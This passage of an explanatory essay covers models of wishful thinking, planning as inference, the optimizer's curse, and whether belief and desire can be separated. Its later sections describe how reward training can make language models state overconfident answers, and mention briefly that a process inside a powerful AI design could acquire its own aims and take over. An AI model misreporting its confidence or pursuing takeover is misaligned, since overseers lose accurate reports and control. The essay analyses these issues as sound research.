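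If θ is negative, the formula describes a pessimist. At θ = −1, the shipowner's credence falls from 0.6 to 0.36. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use this version to model people who distrust their understanding of the economy and prepare for the worst plausible case. Caplin and Leahy accept that evidence supports both versions, and leave the question of when each applies to future research. Until that is known, a theorist who chooses the sign of θ after seeing the results can explain any error, as Schopenhauer could by appealing to hope or fear.

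### Wishes that work like evidence

*Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2011) derives the same formula without assuming that anyone enjoys or chooses a belief. It assumes only that beliefs depend on desires in a way that meets four conditions. Suppose a ship may arrive on time, arrive late or sink. First, the owner's desires cannot make him rule out an outcome he would otherwise think possible, or accept as possible one he would otherwise rule out. Second, if sinking becomes worse for him, this may change how likely he thinks it is, but not how likely he thinks a late arrival is compared with a punctual one. Third, if all three outcomes become better for him by the same amount, his beliefs stay the same. Fourth, very small changes in what he wants have very small effects on what he believes.

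The first three conditions imply that desire multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that depends only on that outcome's utility. They also imply that the ratio between two factors depends only on the difference between the two utilities. If the factor doubles when utility rises from 0 to 1, it must double again from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. Together with the fourth condition, this means the factor must be an exponential function of utility. The proof needs at least three possible outcomes. If the only outcomes are "sound" and "unsound", the second condition rules nothing out, and other formulas also satisfy all four conditions.

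Mayraz points out that his formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with utility in place of evidence. At θ = 1, the owner's wish raises his credence as much as a survey that favoured soundness by 2.7 to 1. The owner reasons as if his interests had affected the condition of the hull.

The two models differ on which desires affect belief. Caplin and Leahy's agent adopts different beliefs for each action he considers, so he is drawn to uncertain options, which leave him more room for hope. In Mayraz's model, beliefs depend on what the agent already has at stake before he chooses, so he has no general taste for gambling. A 1968 study found that people at a racetrack were more confident in their horse after betting than while waiting to bet. On Mayraz's account, placing the bet gave them a reason to want the horse to win, which raised their confidence even though they had learned nothing new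 about it.

Mayraz also argues that harsher punishments may fail to deter optimistic criminals. Suppose a burglar has a 30 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty has a utility of −1, and θ = 1. He will estimate his chance of being caught at about 14 per cent. If the penalty doubles, his estimate will fall to about 5 per cent, because he now has more reason to hope he gets away. His expected penalty therefore falls from 0.14 to 0.11. Catching more burglars works better because it changes the evidence without strengthening the wish to get away.

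Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed a different model of comforting beliefs in 2005. As Caplin and Leahy describe it, the agent chooses his beliefs once, at the beginning of life, and then updates them as a Bayesian would. Departing from the evidence harms him only through the bad decisions it leads to, and he uses accurate probabilities to weigh this harm against the pleasure of hope. Mayraz notes that such an agent would be wildly optimistic when little depended on his beliefs and completely realistic when the stakes were very high. Mayraz's wheat-price experiment counts against this prediction.

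### How much depends on the exponential form

The exponential form follows from particular assumptions. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2024) shows that a large family of other costs also makes the agent shift probability towards outcomes with high utility, but by different amounts. One of these costs squares the gap between each credence and the probability that the evidence supports, then divides the result by that probability. If δ is the weight the shipowner gives to this cost, his credence that his ship is sound becomes 0.6 + 0.12/δ. This is 0.72 when δ is 1, and he is certain when δ is 0.3 or less. He could never reach certainty under the exponential formula. Some costs in the family also allow an agent to give a positive probability to an outcome that the evidence rules out, provided it is the best one.

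*Twisting the truth* (Kovach, 2020) presents a more general model, in which people give more weight to states of the world where their possessions do well. The weight can be any increasing function of utility. For example, a woman who would normally prefer an electric car may prefer a petrol one after inheriting shares in an oil company, because she now thinks strict environmental laws are less likely. Mayraz's formula is a special case of this model that makes sharper predictions.

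Some of those predictions fit the experiments badly. The formula shifts the logarithm of the odds in proportion to the difference in utility. Suppose the prospect of losing 10p raises someone's credence in the safe answer from 0.50 to 0.52. If losing £5 matters fifty times as much to them, that prospect should raise their credence to 0.98. But when Engelmann and colleagues increased the possible loss from 10p to £5, people's bias rose by only about 3 percentage points. Dread may not grow in proportion to money, but in that case researchers would have to measure dread before they could use the formula to predict the effect of stakes.

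The evidence also seems to conflict with Mayraz's third condition, which implies that losing 50p from a starting sum should have the same effect as failing to gain 50p, since the difference between the two outcomes is the same. Engelmann and colleagues found that possible losses made people too hopeful but possible gains did not. Unless hedging explains this, people's hopes depend partly on whether they think of an outcome as a loss, and not just on how it compares with the alternatives. The formula has not been shown to give the correct size of the effect in people, so it is most useful as a simple description of how a wish could combine with evidence.

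### Planning by assuming success

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes planning as inference, a method that turns choosing actions into a problem about probabilities. The programmer starts with a model of how likely each result of each action is, and adds a variable at every step that stands for success. The probability of success is the exponential of the reward. If necessary, the programmer first lowers all the rewards by the same amount so that no probability exceeds 1. The algorithm then treats success as already observed and calculates which actions would probably have come before it.

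By Bayes' rule, the probability of any course of events, given success, is proportional to

(its ordinary probability) × exp(its total reward).

This is exponential tilting with θ = 1. When every action has exactly one possible result, tilting does no harm, since it simply makes actions with higher rewards more probable. But when results depend partly on chance, the calculation tilts the chances too. An action that leads to outcomes with values v₁, v₂ and so on then receives a value of

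ln(p₁ × exp(v₁) + p₂ × exp(v₂) + …),

which is the same expression as the ln Z of Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker.

Suppose the algorithm can choose between a sure reward of 2 and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 10 and a 90 per cent chance of nothing. The gamble's average reward is 1, but its value under the formula is ln(0.1 × exp(10) + 0.9), or 7.70, well above the sure reward's value of 2. Given success, the probability that the gamble yielded 10 is 99.96 per cent. If the gamble lost 100 instead of yielding nothing, its average reward would be −89, but its value under the formula would still be 7.70.

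Programmers can reduce the effect by dividing every reward by a number called the temperature, which plays the role of 1/θ, and multiplying the final result by the same number. The figures above are for a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10, the original gamble has a value of 1.59, which is less than the sure reward. At temperatures close to 0, the gamble's value approaches 10, as if the prize were guaranteed.

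The mistake is to treat "what probably happened, given that I succeeded?" as the same question as "what should I do in order to succeed?" Nearly everyone who became rich from a lottery ticket bought a winning one, but that is no reason to buy a ticket. Levine explains that the calculation in effect wrongly assumes the agent can choose the results of its actions as well as the actions, subject only to a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. An agent with that power would sensibly prevent the unlikely disasters in its risky plans. The penalty is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Caplin and Leahy's agent accepts it in order to feel better about the future, whereas the planning algorithm arrives at the same optimism because the question is badly posed.

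Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed, so the algorithm may adjust the probabilities of its own actions but not the model's probabilities for their results. The value of an action then depends on the ordinary average of what follows it. The gamble has a value of 1, and the sure reward has a value of 2.

The corrected algorithm still chooses partly at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these values, so it takes the gamble 27 per cent of the time, compared with 99.7 per cent before the correction. This randomness affects only what the algorithm does, so it is not wishful thinking. It can be useful while the algorithm is still learning and has to try different actions. Levine shows that the corrected method is still a form of approximate inference, in which the algorithm searches for the best match to the tilted probabilities among distributions that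 leave the dynamics unchanged.

### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, seems to merge belief and desire more completely. It grew out of an attempt to explain how living things keep quantities such as blood sugar within a healthy range. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, describe its models as giving the agent two sets of probabilities. The first, called the generative model, covers hidden states, observations and the effects of actions. In the second, the observations the agent prefers are the most probable. In these models, an animal that needs its blood sugar at a certain level therefore has a high prior expectation of observing that level.

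The theory combines the two sets of probabilities into a single reference function. The agent then adjusts its estimates of the hidden states and its tendencies to act so as to reduce variational free energy, which measures how badly they fit this function. The theory treats adjusting the estimates as perception and adjusting the tendencies as action.

In active inference, the agent expects to observe what it wants, which sounds like wishful thinking by design. Defenders can answer that belief and desire stay distinct in the model, because the modeller specifies what is likely to happen separately from what the agent seeks and can change either without changing the other. On this reading, "prior expectation" is a technical name for a preference. An animal can prefer a healthy level of blood sugar while correctly perceiving that its level is low.

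That is true of the model's inputs, but whether it is true of its results depends on how the modeller combines the two sets of probabilities. One method multiplies them. Suppose the generative model gives a ship already at sea a 0.6 chance of arriving, and the preferences give arrival a probability of 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.54 for arrival and 0.04 for a wreck, which rescales to a 0.93 probability of arrival. The agent cannot help the ship, so its preference has changed only its forecast. Gottwald and Braun show that this method is a special case of planning as inference, with the logarithm of the preferred probability as the reward. It therefore has the same optimism that Levine corrected.

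The more common method scores each action by how well its predicted results suit the agent's preferences, and makes actions with better scores more probable. Desire then affects the choice of action, and the predictions for each action can stay accurate. But Gottwald and Braun point out that the score depends on the agent's estimates of hidden states, which perception is supposed to adjust. If the agent reduced a single quantity, it could do so partly by adopting estimates that gave its actions better scores. In practice, modellers avoid this by adjusting the estimates for each action without regard to the score, and only then choosing among the actions. Gottwald and Braun object that this separation of belief from desire is a design choice and does not follow from the theory. It also means giving up the claim that perception and action minimise the same quantity.

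Critics also object that the theory does not specify how to combine the two sets of probabilities. In their simulations of an agent finding its way around a grid, different proposed methods led to very different behaviour. Some common simplifications treat successive hidden states as independent, and an agent that used them could fail to head for its goal at all.

Another problem is that writing a preference as a probability can give an agent a reason to match that probability. Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to safe arrival and 0.1 to a wreck, and it can send either a ship that is sure to arrive or one with a 10 per cent chance of sinking. An early version of active inference scores actions by how closely their predicted results match the preferred probabilities, so the agent would choose the riskier ship. Later versions also penalise actions whose results would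 vary even if the agent knew the hidden state. With this penalty, the agent would refuse a 10 per cent risk from unpredictable weather but accept the same risk from a hull that might be rotten, because knowing the state of the hull would settle the result. Gottwald and Braun point out more generally that preferences among actions can change completely in this way even though the probability of every observation stays the same. A defender could reduce the problem by raising the preference for safety from 0.9 to 0.999, but an agent that simply maximised expected utility would not have the problem.

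### The optimizer's curse

A shipowner who sends out whichever ship does best in a quick survey will tend to overrate that ship, even if his wishes don't bias the surveys. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose an agent has three options, each truly worth 0, and estimates each value with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The average disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten options and 2.51 with a hundred. An agent that wanted the lowest value, and so picked the lowest of three estimates, would underestimate its option by 0.85 on average.

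The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards the value the agent expected beforehand, and to move it further when the error is likely to be large. If the true values of the options average 0 and vary as much as the errors do, the agent should halve each estimate. An option with an estimate of 1.6 is then worth 0.8 on average, even if the agent chose it because it looked best. In the first example all the options are worth 0, so an agent that knew they did not vary would ignore its estimates. The remedy therefore depends on how accurately the agent knows beforehand how much the options vary.

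A second remedy is to make two independent sets of estimates, using the first to pick an option and the second to estimate its value. Errors in the second set do not affect the choice, so the average overestimate in the example falls from 0.85 to 0.

The curse is a particular problem in Q-learning, a widely used method of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning system keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. To update an estimate, it adds the reward it has just received to the highest estimate among the actions available next. If there are three such actions, all truly worth 0, and the estimates have the errors described above, the estimate for the step before them will be too high by 0.85 on average. That error then carries into the estimate for the step before that. In a simplified chain of ten such choices, with new errors of the same size at each,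 the estimate at the start would be too high by about 8.5. Real systems reduce random errors by averaging over many attempts, but some errors persist when a neural network supplies the estimates.

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, applies the second remedy. The system keeps two sets of estimates, and uses one to pick the best next action and the other to value it. This can slightly underestimate the value of the best action when the actions' true values differ, because the first set will sometimes pick an inferior one. Later algorithms use the smaller of two estimates so that their errors fall on the low side.

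Trying an action also helps correct overestimates, since a system that overrates an action will take it, receive less than it predicted and lower the estimate. A system that learns offline, from a fixed record of past decisions, can't correct itself this way, and the actions it overrates most may be ones that hardly appear in the record. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* begins its chapter on offline learning with what it calls the pessimism principle, which usually means lowering the estimated value of any action for which the record contains little evidence.

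These remedies do not replace Levine's. A planning algorithm with perfect estimates would still prefer the 10 per cent chance of 10 to the sure 2 if it used the uncorrected formula, because the formula inflates the odds of winning. An algorithm that held the dynamics fixed but had only rough estimates of many gambles would average the outcomes correctly and still tend to choose a gamble it had overrated.

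## Whether belief and desire can be separated in one agent

Anyone who accuses the shipowner of wishful thinking assumes that his belief about the hull is separate from his wish for a safe voyage. His behaviour may not be enough to tell the two apart. An owner who sends his ship out may care about the passengers and be very sure the ship is sound, or he may be only 60% confident and not care about them. Decision theorists have tried to work out when an agent's choices reveal both what it believes and what it wants.

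### Savage's derivation

In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive both credences and utilities from an agent's preferences. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that Savage's theory distinguishes states of nature, such as the ship being sound, from outcomes, such as winning a pound. Every act assigns an outcome to each state.

In a simplified version of the method, an owner called Hale compares two bets. One pays £1 if his ship is sound, and the other pays £1 if someone draws a white ball from an urn of 100. If he likes the bets equally when 60 of the balls are white, his credence that the ship is sound is 0.6. His other choices then reveal his utilities. For instance, if he doesn't mind whether he sails or stays in port, a wreck must be one and a half times as bad for him as a safe voyage is good. Savage proved that when an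 agent's preferences meet certain conditions, only one set of credences fits those preferences.

The method assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose this is true of Hale, for whom £1 is worth 1 whether or not his ship is sound. Another owner, Marsh, has a credence of 0.8 that his ship is sound. A wreck would leave him poor, so to him £1 is worth 2 if the ship is unsound and 0.75 if it is sound. Each man would gain £10 from a safe voyage and lose £15 in a wreck.

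| | Hale | Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the ship is sound | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Value of gaining £10 if she is sound | 10 | 7.5 |
| Value of losing £15 if she is not | −15 | −30 |
| Expected utility of sailing | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 | 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 30 = 0 |

The two owners will also agree about every other bet on their ships, because only the product of credence and value affects a choice. For each pound at stake, that product is 0.6 for both men if the ship is sound and 0.4 if it is not. Marsh is therefore indifferent between betting on the ship and betting on the urn when there are 60 white balls, so Savage's method gives him a credence of 0.6 instead of his actual 0.8.

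A proper scoring rule leads to the same mistake if the penalties are in money. If Marsh states a probability of p, Brier's rule gives him an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.75 × (1 − p)² + 0.2 × 2 × p², which is smallest when p is 0.6. Mayraz worried about this hedging in his experiment on wheat prices. Financial traders deliberately make a similar substitution when they price contracts with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which give extra weight to the states in which people most need money.

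It is hard to rescue the method by describing the outcomes more fully, so that "£1 and a safe ship" and "£1 and a wreck" are different outcomes. Savage's theory requires preferences among all the ways of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that delivers a safe ship in the state where the ship sinks. Broome's example of such an act is a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. He also doubts that outcomes ever have a value independent of what the agent believes. One of Savage's examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends, but how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp and drown.

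According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu reduced the number of impossible acts in 2018, obtaining essentially Savage's result with only two acts that have the same outcome in every state. This requirement is much weaker than Savage's, but it still includes something whose value doesn't depend on the state.

Another approach is to ask the agent more questions. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries that specify the probability of each combination of state and prize. We could ask Hale and Marsh to imagine that a wreck and a safe arrival are equally likely, and then ask in which case they would rather receive £1. Hale would have no preference, while Marsh would much rather have it after a wreck. Once we know how much they value money in each state,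 we can work out their credences from their ordinary bets. But we can't offer Marsh a real choice based on imagined probabilities, so for this extra evidence we have to rely on what he says he would prefer.

### Turning probability into utility

Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a statement is roughly how welcome the news of its truth would be, does without the distinction between states and outcomes. The agent has preferences among propositions, such as "I swim with friends", and each proposition has both a probability and a utility. If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

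U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker found conditions under which preferences among propositions have such a representation. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) interprets this result for philosophers. Preferences can reveal probabilities without artificial bets. Suppose A and B are equally desirable, at 10, while C has a utility of 0 and a probability of 0.2. If A also has a probability of 0.2, "A or C" has a utility of 5. If B has a probability of 0.3, "B or C" has a utility of 6. The agent's preference for "B or C" shows that she thinks B is more likely than A. Broome admits that this test makes sense only to someone who already accepts expected utility theory, but points out that the same is true of Savage's.

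The theory uses fewer preferences as data, so it determines credences less tightly. The AI researcher Abram Demski illustrates this with a traveller at a fork in the road. In one world, the left path leads to a rich and generous city, with a utility of 1, and the right path leads to bandits, at −1. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp, at −0.5, and the right path to a pleasant village, at 0.5. The traveller thinks the worlds are equally likely and has no idea which way she will go, so each of the four possibilities has a probability of 0.25. Going left has an expected utility of 0.25 and going right −0.25, so she should go left.

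Now draw an arrow for each possibility. Its horizontal length is the probability, its height is the probability times the utility, and its slope is therefore the utility. To combine two possibilities that exclude each other, we lay their arrows end to end. If we rotate all the arrows anticlockwise by the same angle, the steeper of any two stays the steeper, provided they all still point to the right. A rotation of 30 degrees turns a probability P and utility U into

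new horizontal length = 0.866 × P − 0.5 × P × U

new height = 0.5 × P + 0.866 × P × U.

The new utility is the height divided by the horizontal length. Dividing the new horizontal lengths by their total gives probabilities that add up to 1.

| | Probability | Utility | Rotated probability | Rotated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| Right, to the bandits | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
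| Left, to the swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| Right, to the village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |

The difference between the two paths has grown from 2 to 4 in the first world and from 1 to about 1.45 in the second. (Demski mistakenly gives 0.9 for the second world.) Going left now has an expected utility of 0.97 and going right 0.29, so the traveller still goes left, but her reasons look quite different. Going left is now evidence that she is in the world with the swamp, since the probability of the first world is 0.25 if she goes left and 0.69 if she goes right. She goes left anyway because the city is now worth so much to her.

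Bolker's uniqueness theorem describes all the changes of this kind that preserve preferences. They turn a utility U into (aU + b) ÷ (cU + d), where ad − bc is positive. The probabilities change only if c is not 0. Every proposition must keep a positive probability, which limits the rotation. If the city had a utility of 2, a 30-degree rotation would tip its arrow past the vertical and make its probability negative, but a 20-degree rotation would still work.

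If utilities have no upper limit, some arrows are so close to the vertical that no anticlockwise rotation is possible. If utilities have no lower limit, no clockwise rotation is possible. Broome explains that an agent whose utilities are unbounded in both directions therefore has only one set of credences. He adds that nobody has found an intuitive description of such an agent's preferences. Unbounded utilities need not involve anything extremely good or bad, since a scale with a lower limit but no upper limit can always be converted into a scale with both.

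### Whether probability has a basis of its own

In this example, the original probabilities are the only ones that make the traveller's choice of path independent of which world she is in. One might reply that this singles them out, because she knows that her choice neither affects which world she is in nor is evidence about it. Savage's theory builds in a requirement of this kind, because the probabilities of its states cannot depend on what the agent does. But someone who thinks that credences only summarise preferences cannot appeal to what the traveller knows, since that is another credence. We also can't assume independence in every case. Broome describes someone playing a game against a twin who thinks exactly as she does, so her own choice is good evidence of her twin's.

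Philosophers also disagree about whether the traveller should have any probability for going left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes, Isaac Levi argued that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz consider them meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued, without mentioning desire, that anyone who measures plausibility with numbers and reasons consistently must follow the rules of probability. Some philosophers reach the same conclusion by considering accuracy. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that a ship is sound and also 0.6 that it is not. Under Brier's rule, her penalties add up to 0.52 whether or not the ship is sound. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1 as the rules of probability require, would give a total penalty of 0.50, so they are more accurate in either case.

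These arguments explain why credences should obey the laws of probability, but the traveller's rotated credences obey them too. The evidence is what counts against the rotated credences. Jaynes also required people to treat two possibilities alike when they have the same information about both, and the traveller has no information that connects her path with the swamp. If the two worlds are equally common whichever way travellers turn, a credence of 0.25 in the first world after turning left has an expected penalty of about 0.31, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. This gives her a good reason to have the original credences, but to conclude that she does have them, we must also assume she is reasonable.

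Joyce's book chapter *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* argues that it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire. It begins with two rankings, one of how likely the agent thinks things are and one of how much she wants them, and proves that together they fix a single set of credences. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions both unbounded utility and judgments of comparative probability as ways to make the credences unique. Because Joyce starts with separate rankings, a critic could say that he has assumed the separation he needed to prove. Still, someone who has a ship's survey and no plans to sail can judge that the ship is probably sound, and it would be strange to deny that she has this opinion until a preference reveals it.

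According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists think a preference is a kind of judgment that explains choices, rather than the choices themselves. If so, we can look for the causes of Marsh's behaviour and not only observe it. He may have one mental state that changes when he reads a survey and another that changes when he inherits money. The first would be his credence and the second his valuation of money, even if his bets reveal only the product of the two. An engineer who could look inside a machine might find that its credences and valuations are separate parts, and could change one to see whether the other changed.

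This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks the mathematics alone shows that belief and desire are not distinct. Two descriptions can predict the same choices even if only one describes how the agent works. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives an extreme example, in which we multiply every credence by 9 and add 1. Hale's 0.6 becomes 6.4 and his 0.4 becomes 4.6. If the decision rule then subtracts 1 from each number before multiplying it by the utility, he makes the same choices as before. Few people would conclude that there is no fact about whether Hale is 60 per cent confident. But the reply works only for agents whose inner workings do divide roughly into beliefs and desires.

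### Inferring what people want from what they do

Engineers who want an AI system to learn what people value face a similar problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it, which scores each action in each situation. Engineers usually assume that people choose the best action, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the system has to infer their errors as well as their goals.

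Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Suppose the system knows exactly what a shipowner would do in every situation. It could conclude that he wants money and safety and is a little too optimistic. It could also conclude:

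- that he wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever he wanted
- that he wants to do exactly what he does in each situation, and is perfectly rational
- that he wants to avoid doing exactly what he does, and always picks the worst option.

Watching him for longer would not help, since the system already knows everything he would do. If it picks the wrong reward function and acts on it, the result could be very bad for him. Armstrong and Mindermann, building on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, measure this in terms of regret, which is how far the result falls short of the best available. They show that whatever the system does, its regret would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

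When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any such pair has to generate the owner's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than that behaviour. The three absurd explanations need only a description of the behaviour and a few short instructions, so they are close to the minimum length. The sensible explanation needs extra information about how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of human bias would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

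We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we reverse everything the owner wants and make his planner pursue the opposite of whatever goals it is given, he behaves as before, and the program is hardly any longer.

Part of this argument is unproven. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a number are short. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is complicated, citing the number of biases psychologists have found and disagreements about what is rational.

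They propose giving the system "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational, and they could not have learned this from behaviour alone. A system that assumed, for instance, that shipowners prefer not to drown could rule out many absurd explanations. Evidence about how the owner's mind works could rule out others, such as the idea that he would act the same way whatever he wanted. But someone would still have to decide which of his mental processes count as wanting and which as error.

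### The obliqueness thesis

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor thinks that real agents don't tend to divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed, so an engineer may not find separate parts for each. Her obliqueness thesis is an alternative to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The names come from a geometric picture in which goals and intelligence are at right angles if an agent can become more intelligent without any change in its goals. They lie along one diagonal if all agents come to want the same thing as they become more intelligent. Taylor rejects both views because she thinks that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without giving all agents the same ones.

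One of her arguments is that only an agent with unlimited computing power could have exact credences and utilities. *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the difficulty with a robot that has opinions about just 50 independent propositions, which can be true or false in about 1.1 quadrillion combinations. The robot would need a credence and a utility for each combination. Real agents have to take shortcuts. Taylor argues that less intelligent agents will therefore be far from having ideal credences and utilities, while more intelligent ones will come closer, so what an agent values depends partly on how intelligent it is.

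But a shortcut doesn't have to mix beliefs with values. The same chapter explains how programmers can reduce the memory the robot needs by treating some facts as independent of others, and by assigning utilities only to the few features of the world that matter to it. The robot's beliefs and values would then be rough, but still stored separately. The chapter also notes that expected utility theory specifies which act to choose without requiring anyone to calculate. Habits and rules of thumb can often lead an agent to the same act.

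Taylor's most original argument uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It runs a market in which more and more computer programs bet on such statements, while a theorem prover settles the bets it can. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, and their probabilities can end up at almost any number, depending on how the market started. These probabilities resemble values because no amount of computation will force two markets to agree on them. They also resemble beliefs because they change as the programs find connections between statements. If someone added a term for "good" to the language in which the programs bet, the probabilities of statements about what is good would shift in the same way.

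This is a clear example of something that is neither a typical belief nor a typical value. It doesn't show that every agent must keep its values in this form, because a designer could store the goal outside the market. Taylor replies that such simple divisions have a poor record. When researchers imagine giving such a design enormous computing power, they often find that some process inside it could acquire its own aims and take over. One critic answers that designers could build in defences against this. The dispute is about designs that nobody has tested at that scale.

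Learning can also destroy the terms in which an agent states its goals. Suppose a navigator wants above all to reach the edge of the world, and then learns that the world is round. He could look for the farthest point from home instead, or for the last uncharted coast, but he can't work out from geography which of these he really wanted. Taylor thinks this happens to intelligent agents repeatedly as they replace one picture of the world with a better one. A critic suggests that there may be a general method for translating goals from an old picture into a new one, and that researchers' not having found it is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Taylor responds that new theories rarely preserve the structure of old ones exactly, and that choosing the least distorting translation already involves a preference.

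She also argues that human brains look too tangled to contain a separate store of values. People revise what they say they value after talking and reflecting, and then act differently. The AI company Conjecture makes a similar claim about everyday disagreements in *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023). In its example, someone finds it hard to accept a colleague's criticism of her idea for a new tool because her beliefs about whether the tool would work are mixed up with her affection for the idea. According to Conjecture, people can separate the two, but only with effort and for one question at a time. A defender of separate beliefs and values could describe the example as ordinary motivated reasoning. Changes in what people say they value are also ambiguous, as with the woman who gave up meat after reading about slaughterhouses.

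Taylor points out that Yudkowsky's argument from the aliens who pay for paperclips relies on being able to exchange beliefs for desires without changing behaviour. People who believed in the payment would act as if they wanted paperclips for their own sake. This doesn't make it a bad argument, since it only needs to show that an intelligent agent could behave this way. Taylor accepts that an agent devoted to paperclips seems possible. She mainly disputes the claim that intelligence makes no difference to which goals an agent is likely to have.

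The size of that difference is hard to estimate. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, but she admits she doesn't know exactly what the angle would measure. One of her readers guessed 60 degrees.

Even if Taylor is right about how minds are built, desire could distort belief in a detectable way. Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking by changing only whether a pattern had bad consequences for people, without looking for separate parts of the brain. An experimenter could do the same with an agent whose beliefs and values were thoroughly entangled, as long as it made judgments that were right or wrong and did not gain by misreporting them.

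## What training by reward does to the stated beliefs of language models

Engelmann and colleagues could detect wishful thinking in people because their participants gained nothing by misreporting what they saw. Language models are harder to test because developers reward them for the same answers that researchers want to treat as reports of belief.

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next piece of a text. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

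### Three things that reward might change

Suppose a language model reads a survey of the shipowner's old ship, and he asks it whether she is sound. The model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which may carry information that supports a probability of 0.6 that she is. It may then write out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it states an answer such as "Yes, she is sound". Training by reward might change the information, the reasoning or the answer, and it can change one without changing the others.

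Researchers often begin by checking calibration. A model is well calibrated if, when it is 70 per cent confident, it is right about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration is measured over many answers, so it gives little information about any one of them. If six ships in ten are sound, a model that gave every ship a 0.6 probability of being sound would be perfectly calibrated without having learned anything about any particular ship.

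Researchers test how a model behaves under pressure by asking it the same question with and without a remark that favours one answer. If the answer changes, the remark caused the change, but the model may have treated the remark as evidence or simply gone along with it.

Researchers can also train a probe, a small program that predicts something about the model, such as its final answer, from its activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about what it predicts, but the model may never use that information.

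### Why rewarded models seem overconfident

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by asking a model each question 50 times and grouping the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70 per cent. They ran more than 650 experiments with models of many sizes on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the models given further training were overconfident.

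Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation for the base models relies on the logarithmic score, the proper scoring rule that developers use in the first stage of training. If a model were 70 per cent confident on questions that it got right only 60 per cent of the time, it could improve its score by moving some probability away from its most probable answers. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would help. They assume that training finds these easy improvements, but have only partly proved this. The explanation also requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up giving each answer.

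Reward removes a model's incentive to be calibrated, even if only correct answers are rewarded. Suppose a model's information supports a probability of 0.6 that each of many similar ships is sound, and that it receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it says "sound" 60 per cent of the time and "unsound" otherwise, its average reward will be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always says "sound", its average reward will be 0.6. Training will therefore push it towards always saying "sound", and a researcher who measures its confidence by asking 50 times will record 100 per cent. A person paid for correct answers would also say "sound" every time while remaining only 60 per cent sure.

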